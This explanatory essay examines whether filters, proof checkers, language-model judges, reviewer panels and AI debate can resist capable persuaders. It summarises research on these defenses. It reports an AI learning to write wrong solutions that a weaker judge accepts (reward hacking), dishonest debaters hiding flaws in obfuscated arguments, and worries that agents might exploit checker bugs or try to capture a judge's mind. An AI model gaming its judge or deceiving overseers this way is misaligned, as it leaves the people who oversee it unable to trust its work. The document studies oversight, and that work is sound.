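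A reviewer can't avoid persuasion as easily as a voter can. A voter can ask the chatbot for recipes instead of discussing basic income, but a loan officer has to read the application. She gives it her full attention for as long as her job requires, and the applicant chooses the subject. In this respect, she is more like the paid participants than the people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. She has some advantages over the paid participants, because she expects applicants to exaggerate and can ask for documents.

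In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier made the broadest case that people are much less gullible than is commonly supposed. He argued that if listeners had regularly lost by believing what others told them, evolution would have made them stop listening. Instead, we check claims against what we already believe, ask for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and what he stands to gain. When none of this settles the matter, we tend to keep our old opinion. Mercier thinks this is why most propaganda and advertising accomplishes so little. Field experiments on American elections support him. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 of them and estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of about zero on how people vote in general elections.

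Mercier also points out that people seldom act on the strange things they believe. In 2016, many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. One man went there with a gun to free them. Other believers left the restaurant bad reviews, a mild response to a kidnapping, which suggests that the belief had little effect on what they did.

The experiments partly support this. Quiz takers became wary of an AI that had argued for a wrong answer, and more than half of the attempts to mislead them failed. Users of the slanted chatbot sensed its bias. But the defenses Mercier describes depend on noticing that something is wrong and having time to check it. Most people who used the promoting chatbot noticed nothing, and nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. The AI's advantage over the best debaters disappeared when it had to write at their speed, perhaps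 because people could then examine what it said. Our evolved habit of judging what other people tell us may not work as well against an AI that can produce a plausible page in a second.

Mercier could fairly reply that people are careless about e-books and imaginary purchases because little is at stake, and that they would be more careful if they stood to lose their homes. On average they probably would, but some people do lose their homes to fraud, and a swindler needs to fool only a few. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many email scammers who promise a share of a fortune still claim to be from Nigeria, when almost everyone has heard of that trick. He concluded that the claim saves them time, because skeptical people delete the message at once and the few who reply are the most likely to pay.

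## Can a filter be built that no argument gets past?

A bank could protect its loan officers from swindlers by filtering the applications they see. The simplest filter blocks every application, including one from an honest farmer who wants to build a barn. This filter has perfect soundness, meaning that it never passes anything bad, but no completeness, since it blocks everything good as well.

Most filters can block more bad arguments only by blocking more good ones too. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applications a bank receives each month are fraudulent. A strict setting might pass one fraud and 400 honest applications, and a loose one 20 frauds and 900 honest applications. Even the strict setting may not be nearly sound, because soundness covers everything a persuader could send, and last month's frauds may have been easy to detect.

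For some kinds of claims, a filter can accept true claims and still block every argument for a false one. Suppose a persuader wants a filter to accept that 8,051 isn't a prime number. The filter ignores everything he writes except two whole numbers greater than 1, multiplies them, and accepts the claim if the product is 8,051. He can send 83 and 97. If he made the same claim about a prime, no two numbers would pass, however eloquently he argued.

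### The color-blind checker

That filter works because every true claim of this kind has short evidence that no false one can have. For other claims, nobody knows of any such evidence, but a checker may still be able to test the person making the claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff set out the theory of such tests in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that has very little. The checker can ask questions and toss coins.

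In a common illustration, a color-blind man has two balls that look the same to him. A woman tells him that one is red and the other green. He tests her as follows:

1. He holds one ball in each hand and shows her both.
2. He puts his hands behind his back and secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads he swaps the balls, and if it lands tails he doesn't.
3. He shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.
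4. He does this 20 times, and believes her only if she is right every time.

If the balls differ in color, she can always answer correctly. If they are identical, she sees the same thing whether or not he swapped them, so each answer has a 50 percent chance of being right. She then passes all 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A far more intelligent prover would do no better, because nothing she can see depends on the coin.

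The theory defines the two properties that the man's test needs:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, some prover can get the checker to accept it with high probability.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can get the checker to accept it, except with a small probability.

Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, so the checker doesn't need to know anything about the one he faces. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that he only needs to trust the randomness of his own coin tosses. Yudkowsky's little grey man also makes a machine impossible to persuade, but the machine then rejects true claims as well as false ones.

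The color-blind man has to decide in advance how many attempts to allow. If he lets the woman start again whenever she fails, she has about a 61 percent chance of passing with identical balls within a million attempts. If each attempt has 40 rounds instead of 20, that chance falls to about one in a million.

The test shows him only that the woman can tell the balls apart, not that they differ in color. If both balls are red but one has a scratch, she can still pass every round.

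### Why the coin tosses are secret

If the woman can see the coin in a mirror, she passes the test even when the balls are identical. Her chances also improve if the man skips the coin and swaps the balls as he pleases, because people are bad at choosing randomly. If she can predict his choice 90 percent of the time, she has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of getting through 20 rounds.

In their draft textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) prove that a checker who uses no randomness gains nothing by asking questions, because the prover can predict them all and write out the whole conversation in advance. Such a checker can verify only claims in NP, the class whose true claims have short evidence. The same limit applies to a checker who must never accept a false claim. A checker who tosses coins and tolerates a tiny chance of error can verify claims in PSPACE, which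 researchers believe is a much larger class. For example, a prover can convince him that a huge logic puzzle has no solution, even though she can't prove this by showing him a solution.

The textbook also has a mathematical version of the ball test, which can be illustrated with two maps of airline routes with the city names removed. The prover claims that the two networks are different, meaning that no relabeling of the cities turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks a map, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are the same, the scrambled map could equally well have come from either, so the prover has to guess.

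Arora and Barak present a theorem that anything a checker can verify with secret coin tosses, he can also verify with a different test, two messages longer, in which he shows the prover each toss as he makes it. She still can't know the tosses in advance.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. Experts would normally have read a paper and questioned its author, which would have given him a chance to persuade them. Alpöge instead released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs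 that a computer can check. Reading one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

Lean's users certified the proof the next day, and nobody had to find the argument persuasive or even understand it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 of the proof's files compiled and that its main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One program checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

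But a checking program can have mistakes of its own. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean and a second checker both accepted it, but it was wrong. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, blamed a programming error rather than a flaw in Lean's logic, and reported that the developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. De Moura still thought independent checkers worthwhile, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program to pass, and the second checker's developers had already fixed theirs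 in a newer version.

By October, Lean came with a checker called con-leche that has been proved never to accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that some people had begun to worry that AI agents might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to.

Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, so the same AI was behind both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. Nobody has to take Claude's word for con-leche, though, because Lean's official checker verified the proof that it is sound. Other people's checkers also accepted the Riemann proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what users of con-leche still have to trust: the consistency of set theory, and the software that turns the checker's code into a running program. Some trust will always be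 needed because, as Carroll's Tortoise showed, a demand for justification at every step never ends.

### Did the computer check the right claim?

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

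In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because a sound checker will reject any proof of it. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended claim is worse, because its proof passes and people may think it shows more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

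The Riemann proof is unusually safe in this respect. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) records that Lean's users wrote the formal statement before anyone had a proof. Experts had also examined the statement. Alpöge therefore didn't choose the statement his proof had to match, and two separate tools confirmed the match.

Other statements are much harder to examine. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. To be sure its formal statement is right, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. So a person may still have to make a difficult judgment before relying on a computer to check the proof.

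An AI that translates a written proof into Lean may also change its meaning. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean version doesn't follow the written argument. This means we can learn little from the check about the text people read, though it doesn't cast doubt on what Lean checked.

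### Messages that mislead

A bank would like its filter to check a different claim, that the message will not mislead its reader. Whether that is true depends on the reader. The five true reports of heads misled Nora, but they wouldn't have misled someone who knew there had been ten tosses and that the speaker was leaving out the tails. A filter that checks only the message must either pass it for both readers, which makes the filter unsound, or block it for both, which makes the filter incomplete.

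Even if the filter also had a perfect description of the reader, it would need a definition of "mislead", and there is no agreed formal one. One candidate is that a message misleads someone if it makes her less confident of the truth. But a doctor who honestly reports a false positive to a healthy patient does that, and we wouldn't normally call the report misleading. Another is that a message misleads her if it moves her away from what all the evidence supports. Every message leaves something out, though, so someone has to decide which evidence counts. A letter may also make her beliefs about the farm more accurate while making those about the farmer less so.

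Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer can resolve every ambiguity, even in mathematical writing. Mathematicians try to avoid ambiguity, but a filter would have to handle swindlers, who may use it on purpose.

The bank can get some of what it wants by restricting what applicants may send. It could replace the letter with a form and pass the form only if public registers confirm every answer. If the form has to list all ten tosses in order, nobody can report only the heads. But a farmer whose accounts look bad because of a flood can't explain that unless the form has a box for it, and if it has a box for explanations, the swindler can use it too.

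A valid proof also doesn't make a message safe to read. A Lean file can contain comments, which the proof checker ignores. A swindler could write a misleading letter in the comments of a valid proof, and the checker would still accept the file.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Persuaders can also submit computer programs, as AIs that write software routinely do. A program's behavior is mathematically precise, so a filter for programs avoids the trouble with "mislead". But it is limited by *Rice's theorem*, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

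Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must allow only programs that never open a certain safe. The proof that he can't always decide correctly is short:

1. Take any computation that doesn't involve the safe, and write a program that runs it and then opens the safe.
2. This program is harmless if the computation never stops, and harmful if it does stop.
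3. A gatekeeper who could classify every such program would therefore know which computations stop.
4. But as Turing showed, no algorithm can know this for every computation.

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect classifier of all programs, but it allows a cautious filter that passes the programs it can verify and blocks the rest. Anyone can verify, for example, that a program that prints "no" and stops, whatever the input, never opens the safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore concludes too much from the theorem when it infers that "No effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain."

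A simple, cautious filter passes a program only if its code contains no instruction to open the safe. If the programming language gives no other way to open it, this filter is sound. It is incomplete because it also blocks programs that contain the instruction but never carry it out.

A better filter requires a proof from the programmer that the program is harmless. For example, someone could write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and opens the safe if it finds one. Until November 2026, nobody could have proved this program harmless. Now a filter with a proof checker can pass it if the programmer attaches the proof. Pérez-Acle gives a similar, still unsettled example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

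No filter of this kind can pass every harmless program. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules fails to pass some safe program about as long as the rules themselves, so adding rules helps but always leaves some safe programs out. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar result and sensibly concludes that researchers should work on proof-based verification.

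How much this matters depends on what the gatekeeper has to let through. If he only has to allow certain useful programs, he needs a list that includes all of them and nothing harmful, even if it omits many other safe programs. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that hard cases are rare unless somebody constructs them deliberately. A persuader might construct one, but a cautious filter would block it, as it blocks any program it can't verify.

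### Language models as filters

Messages in ordinary language usually contain nothing to prove, so developers often use a language model to filter them. It can read any letter, including the farmer's account of the flood, and it doesn't get tired. But a language model is itself a mind in the broad sense, and it has its own weaknesses. What it reads can influence its decision, which isn't true of the program that multiplies 83 by 97.

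Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some AI models no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful requests from innocent ones. They require the filter to pass innocent requests with high probability, since otherwise it could reject everything. For filters on outputs, they assume an authority that measures how harmful each answer is, although the filter can't consult it. A real developer has no such authority and would first have to settle what counts as harm. Ball, Gluch and colleagues also ask how anyone could ensure that a filter as capable as the model it guards was itself trustworthy.

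If thousands of banks use the same model, they all have the same weaknesses. A message that fools the filter at one bank will probably fool it at the others, whereas human loan officers differ from one another.

A bank could use several different models and pass only the letters that all of them approve. Yudkowsky's physical argument gives some reason to think this would help, since for any argument there is a possible mind that rejects it, though the bank's models may not include one. Suppose there are five models, a swindler has a 10 percent chance of fooling each, and each wrongly blocks 5 percent of honest letters. If their mistakes are independent, the swindler fools all five about once in 100,000 attempts, but together the models block about 23 percent of honest letters. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because developers train many models on similar text.

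Adding a language model to a sound filter can't make the filter less sound if the model can only block things the filter would have passed. For example, a bank could pass a form only if the registers confirm every answer and the model flags nothing suspicious. A swindler who fools the model still needs the registers to confirm his answers. The bank loses this protection if it lets the model overrule the registers, or if it lets the model interpret the swindler's letter and then checks only that interpretation. The bank could have a second model argue against the first, but then somebody has to judge the debate.

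## Can a human reviewer be made safe against a capable persuader?

If a filter passes letters it can't verify, someone still has to read them. A bank can try to protect that reader by changing how she responds to arguments, limiting what applicants can tell her, requiring several people to agree before it lends, or paying someone to argue the other side. Each protection has a drawback, usually that the bank turns away good proposals along with bad ones.

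### Refusing to be moved

A reviewer can find no flaw in an argument and still not act on it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend who was hiring had complained that he couldn't find people with "the basic skill of believing arguments", by which he meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this "would be a terrible idea" (quoted from the essay's repost on Slate Star Codex).

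Alexander expected that he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person, so anybody with the skill his friend wanted would end up believing whatever Alexander argued for. He had been in that position himself when he read books with eccentric theories of ancient history. He found the theories convincing, then the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Since he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, he went on believing what most historians believe.

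Suppose a persuader's case sounds convincing to a reviewer 90 percent of the time when its conclusion is true and 30 percent of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, a convincing case then triples the odds that the conclusion is true. If a better persuader can make false conclusions sound convincing 90 percent of the time too, the odds shouldn't change. A coherent agent that knows this can ignore how convincing that persuader sounds without losing any information.

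The habit also leads her to reject good arguments. In the 1920s most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's argument that the continents move, and a layman who deferred to them stayed wrong for about forty years. A reviewer also can't treat every argument this way, because her job is to tell good cases from bad ones.

Before she hears any case, a loan officer can decide what evidence she will require. If the bank never lends on a farm that nobody has visited, a swindler needs a real farm as well as a persuasive letter. He may argue that his case is an exception, and some applicants who argue this will be right, but the rule protects her only if she can't waive it during the conversation. Suppose the rule turns away 20 good loans a year, each worth $2,000 to the bank, and prevents a $100,000 swindle every other year. It costs $40,000 a year and saves $50,000. If the swindle came only every third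 year, the rule would lose money. The bank can estimate this for the swindlers it has met, but its records don't show how often a much more capable persuader would succeed.

### Limiting what the persuader can say

A message of k bits can take only 2ᵏ forms. An applicant who may tick one of eight boxes sends 3 bits, and the bank can study in advance how its reviewers respond to all eight. Twenty bits allow about a million possible messages, and 30 bits allow about a billion. Ordinary language reaches these numbers within a few words, because each word from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 13 bits. Any limit on bits also has to cover the whole exchange, since ten rounds of ticking one of eight boxes add up to 30 bits.

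AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* estimates how many queries people could test. Someone who writes a new query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. Since they could generate many at once and would need to test only the suspicious ones, he thought it would be easy to check whether 100 million random queries contained one that would make a careful person stop cooperating. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 100 million queries and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰.

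If 100 million randomly chosen messages all proved harmless, the bank could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three in every 100 million are harmful. But a persuader doesn't choose messages at random, so the test makes the reviewer safe only if the persuader has to choose from tested messages.

Even then, testing can show only that a message has no strange effect on its readers. "The road ahead is clear" would pass any such test but could still send a driver off a collapsed bridge. A short list therefore guards against hypnotic words, if any exist, but the bank still has to check ordinary statements against the facts. The list also gives the farmer no way to explain his flood.

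Christiano's larger idea was to let nobody see the whole message. If a clever argument would turn him against his colleagues, he wrote, showing it to ten copies of him would only produce ten people working against the group. Instead, a group could break a question into parts, and those into smaller parts, until each was too simple to contain a dangerous argument. For example, to find out whether some event helped cause the Great Depression, somebody has to look up when it happened. That person can't tell what the date is for, because many other questions require it too. By Christiano's calculation, if a question has 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole as long as anyone who sees only that part has at most a one in 32 chance of guessing the whole.

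When each member of a group sees only a small part of a task, the group can't do anything that requires one person to take in the whole. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gave translation as an example. If no translator may see an entire French sentence, the translation gets worse, and if the sentence is split finely enough, the group can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss but hoped that enough people working on small parts could still solve hard problems.

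Splitting also does little about omissions. If five people each checked one of Nora's five heads, each could confirm that the toss came up heads, and whoever added up their answers would still make Nora's mistake. To avoid it, somebody has to think to ask how many tosses there were.

### Adding reviewers

Suppose a persuader has a 5 percent chance of fooling any one reviewer, and the bank lends only if three reviewers all approve. If the reviewers err independently, he fools all three with probability 0.05³, which is 0.0125 percent, or one attempt in 8,000. But if any argument that works on one of them works on all of them, his chance is still 5 percent, the same as with a single reviewer.

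So it matters in practice whether some arguments move all humans. Yudkowsky showed that some possible mind rejects any given argument, but the bank may not be able to hire that mind. Its reviewers don't have to be identical for this to be a problem, either. Suppose that a fifth of the time all three respond alike, and otherwise they respond independently. The persuader's chance is then:

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.0125% ≈ 1%

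Hiring more reviewers can't bring this below 1 percent, because nearly all of it comes from the cases in which they respond alike.

A persuader with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

| Who must approve | Chance of fooling them in one attempt | Chance within 300 attempts |
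|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, or three who always respond alike | 5% | Over 99.99% |
| Three who respond alike a fifth of the time | 1% | 95% |
| Three who respond independently | 0.0125% | 3.7% |

The bank can limit the fraudster's attempts by barring him when it catches him. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and each time he fails there is a 20 percent chance that the bank recognizes the fraud and bars him for good. His chance of ever succeeding is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5 percent, however long he keeps trying. This works only if the bank can recognize him when he comes back.

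Adding reviewers who must all approve a proposal makes honest applicants more likely to be rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of good proposals, three independent reviewers who must all approve will reject 27 percent. With a majority vote they would reject only 2.8 percent, but the persuader would have to fool only two of them, which would raise his chance of success from 0.0125 percent to about 0.7 percent.

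*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates how much the errors of AI judges overlap, on a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (the judges always err together). Its estimates are 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of copies of a Qwen3 model, and about 0.7 for juries of MiniMax models. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes 83 cases in which a judging model called Jev was confidently wrong, and a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

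Nobody was trying to cause these errors, and a persuader who looked for shared weaknesses might find more. Human reviewers can share weaknesses too, because colleagues often have the same training. The bank can make their mistakes more independent by giving them different evidence. If one reviewer reads the letter, another visits the farm and a third sees only the tax records, nothing in the letter can fool all three.

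### Setting persuaders against each other

A reviewer who hears only one side has to notice for herself what is missing. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed giving her a second persuader who gains by exposing the first. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses.

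"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand or hear every argument about the two places. The debaters raise the points that decide the answer, because a debater who ignores the strongest objection loses.

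This addresses the kind of persuasion that worked on the hotel manager. An opponent would only have had to add the fact that Kit's lawyer left out to make Kit the only suspect.

Debate could also let a judge settle questions far too big for her to work through. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and she is wrong. The judge can't count them all, so the debate goes like this:

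1. Alice says how many primes there are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these numbers is wrong too.
2. Bob points to a half that she has miscounted.
3. Alice divides that half in two, and they continue in the same way.
4. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Interactive proofs can settle the same class of questions using coin tosses. They called the debate result an analogy, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never gets the last step wrong.

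"AI Safety via Debate" proposes that two AIs argue against each other before a human judge. With real debaters and human judges, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the paper says experiments would have to test. It raises the concern that a judge who already believes a falsehood might not listen to the debater who denies it. It also considers an AI that tries to take over the judge's mind through what it writes. The paper suggests that a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, so if statements have to be short, the opponent has time to point out the attempt.

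### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested the method with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found several ways a dishonest debater could win, and changed the rules to prevent most of them. For example, a debater might say something ambiguous and later claim to have meant whatever suited him. Under the new rules, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when he made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

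They had no fix for the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but can say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 50 steps at random finds the mistake only 5 percent of the time.

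Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors without knowing what they are. Suppose a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent who could always tell which one is false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. The arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones.

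In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the opponent's task. The *prover*, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The *estimator*, Bob, only has to say how probable each of them is, not find the false one. Alice then has to argue that one of his probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If Alice had made the two claims about RSA-2048, Bob could give each a probability of 50 percent. She couldn't show that either number was too low without knowing the factors, so she would lose.

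"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computing power as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if she can find a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A chain of 1,000 independent steps that must all be right isn't stable. If each step is 99.99 percent likely to be right, the conclusion is about 90 percent likely, but if each is 99.9 percent likely, the conclusion is only 37 percent likely. The judge rejects such an argument even when it is correct.

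In practice, a prover could often replace a fragile argument with one built on overlapping evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an AI that has written a large piece of software and wants a reviewer to accept it. The estimator can ask for tests wherever bugs seem likely, without having to find a bug itself. Enough tests together make it probable that the software works, though no single test proves it.

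Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in an early version of the main theorem. The theorem assumes that the judge answers the final, narrow questions correctly. It therefore helps a reviewer who would be confused by a long argument, but not one whom a persuader can mislead about a short question.

### How real judges do

In experiments between 2022 and 2024, short debates about a text didn't help judges who could read it, but debates often helped when only the debaters could see the text. Newer experiments test judges who know less than the debaters but have the same access to the question.

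Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main comparison, each person picked which of two statements was true, heard either one AI adviser or two opposed ones, and then picked again. A single adviser argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

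| What the judges had | Right beforehand | Right afterward |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two opposed advisers, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Two opposed advisers, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Hearing a debate made judges more accurate, while hearing from a single adviser did not. But judges who heard a debate still did only about 8 points better than the 50% expected by chance. They had also started out less accurate than the judges with one adviser, so they had more room to improve.

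Voting improved accuracy further, but discussing the question after the debate did not. In groups that discussed it, accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Across the debate and discussion groups, people were right 61 percent of the time after the debate, but those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. A bank could let reviewers decide only when they are that confident, but someone else would then have to decide about 70 percent of cases.

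A persuader can still gain an advantage in a debate through the style of his argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read and judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a common bias, using the same facts about the case. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person. Only 30 percent of judges could identify the side that used this style, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side.

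The order of speaking mattered even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. A bank can deal with this by showing each order to half of its reviewers. Liu and colleagues also suggest checklists and explicit criteria. Researchers have found that these make courtroom judges' decisions more consistent, but nobody has yet shown that they make judges of AI debates more accurate.

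Because human judges are slow and expensive, developers would like to use a weaker AI as the judge. Results for AI judges vary a lot. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent after debate, though this drop may be due to chance, and with a single adviser it fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges playing the part of particular people were right up to 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges.

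Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a partial explanation. They had an AI solve programming and logic problems and a weaker AI judge whether its answers were right. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's objections as if they were testimony. Where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as they did without it. A single criticism produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. Because the study covered only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

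A persuader who learns from experience is harder to resist than one who doesn't. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. With no critic, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained it to criticize its own solutions before the judge decided, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded only correct answers.

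The critic also needed a length limit. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge was biased toward length. Capping criticisms at 150 words fixed this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its points.

All of this requires an opponent who is able and willing to expose the persuader. A swindler won't bring one, so the bank has to supply an opponent nearly as capable as he is. If the persuader and the opponent are AIs from the same developer, they may also overlook the same things.

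### Arguments that change what the reviewer wants

All these protections assume that the reviewer still wants what she wanted before the conversation. Wei Dai has long worried that AIs could corrupt human values through argument, by accident or on purpose. A loan officer who believes a nonexistent farm is real will find out when the payments stop. But if she comes to believe that banks should give their money away, she will be pleased when the money is gone. Like the father who came to love wine, she will approve of the change in her values because she judges it by the new ones.

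Dai hopes researchers can work out what makes philosophical reasoning correct, so that AIs could help people recognize bad arguments about what to value. He has called for a pause in AI development, presumably lasting decades, to give researchers time for this work. A critic replied that many people would judge any theory of correct reasoning by whether it let them keep their favorite beliefs, and that there may be no good theory to find. Dai conceded that both points were plausible.

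Reviewers don't have to decide by argument alone. If a persuader says he has a cure for cancer, they can test it on patients, and whether the patients recover doesn't depend on how well he talks. The detective debates give this some support. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on other grounds, such as motive or opportunity. Careful judges may be more likely to mention physical evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling reviewers to look for it would help.

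Records can show whether a reviewer has changed, though no test can settle what a bank's goals should be. Before she meets the persuader, she can write down what she wants from the decision and what she would count as a disaster. Colleagues who never heard his argument can then compare her verdict with what she wrote. If the two conflict, her colleagues have a reason to wait before acting on her new view, but not proof that he corrupted her. People who turned against slavery also came to reject things they had once written, and waiting delays changes that are right as well as those that are wrong.
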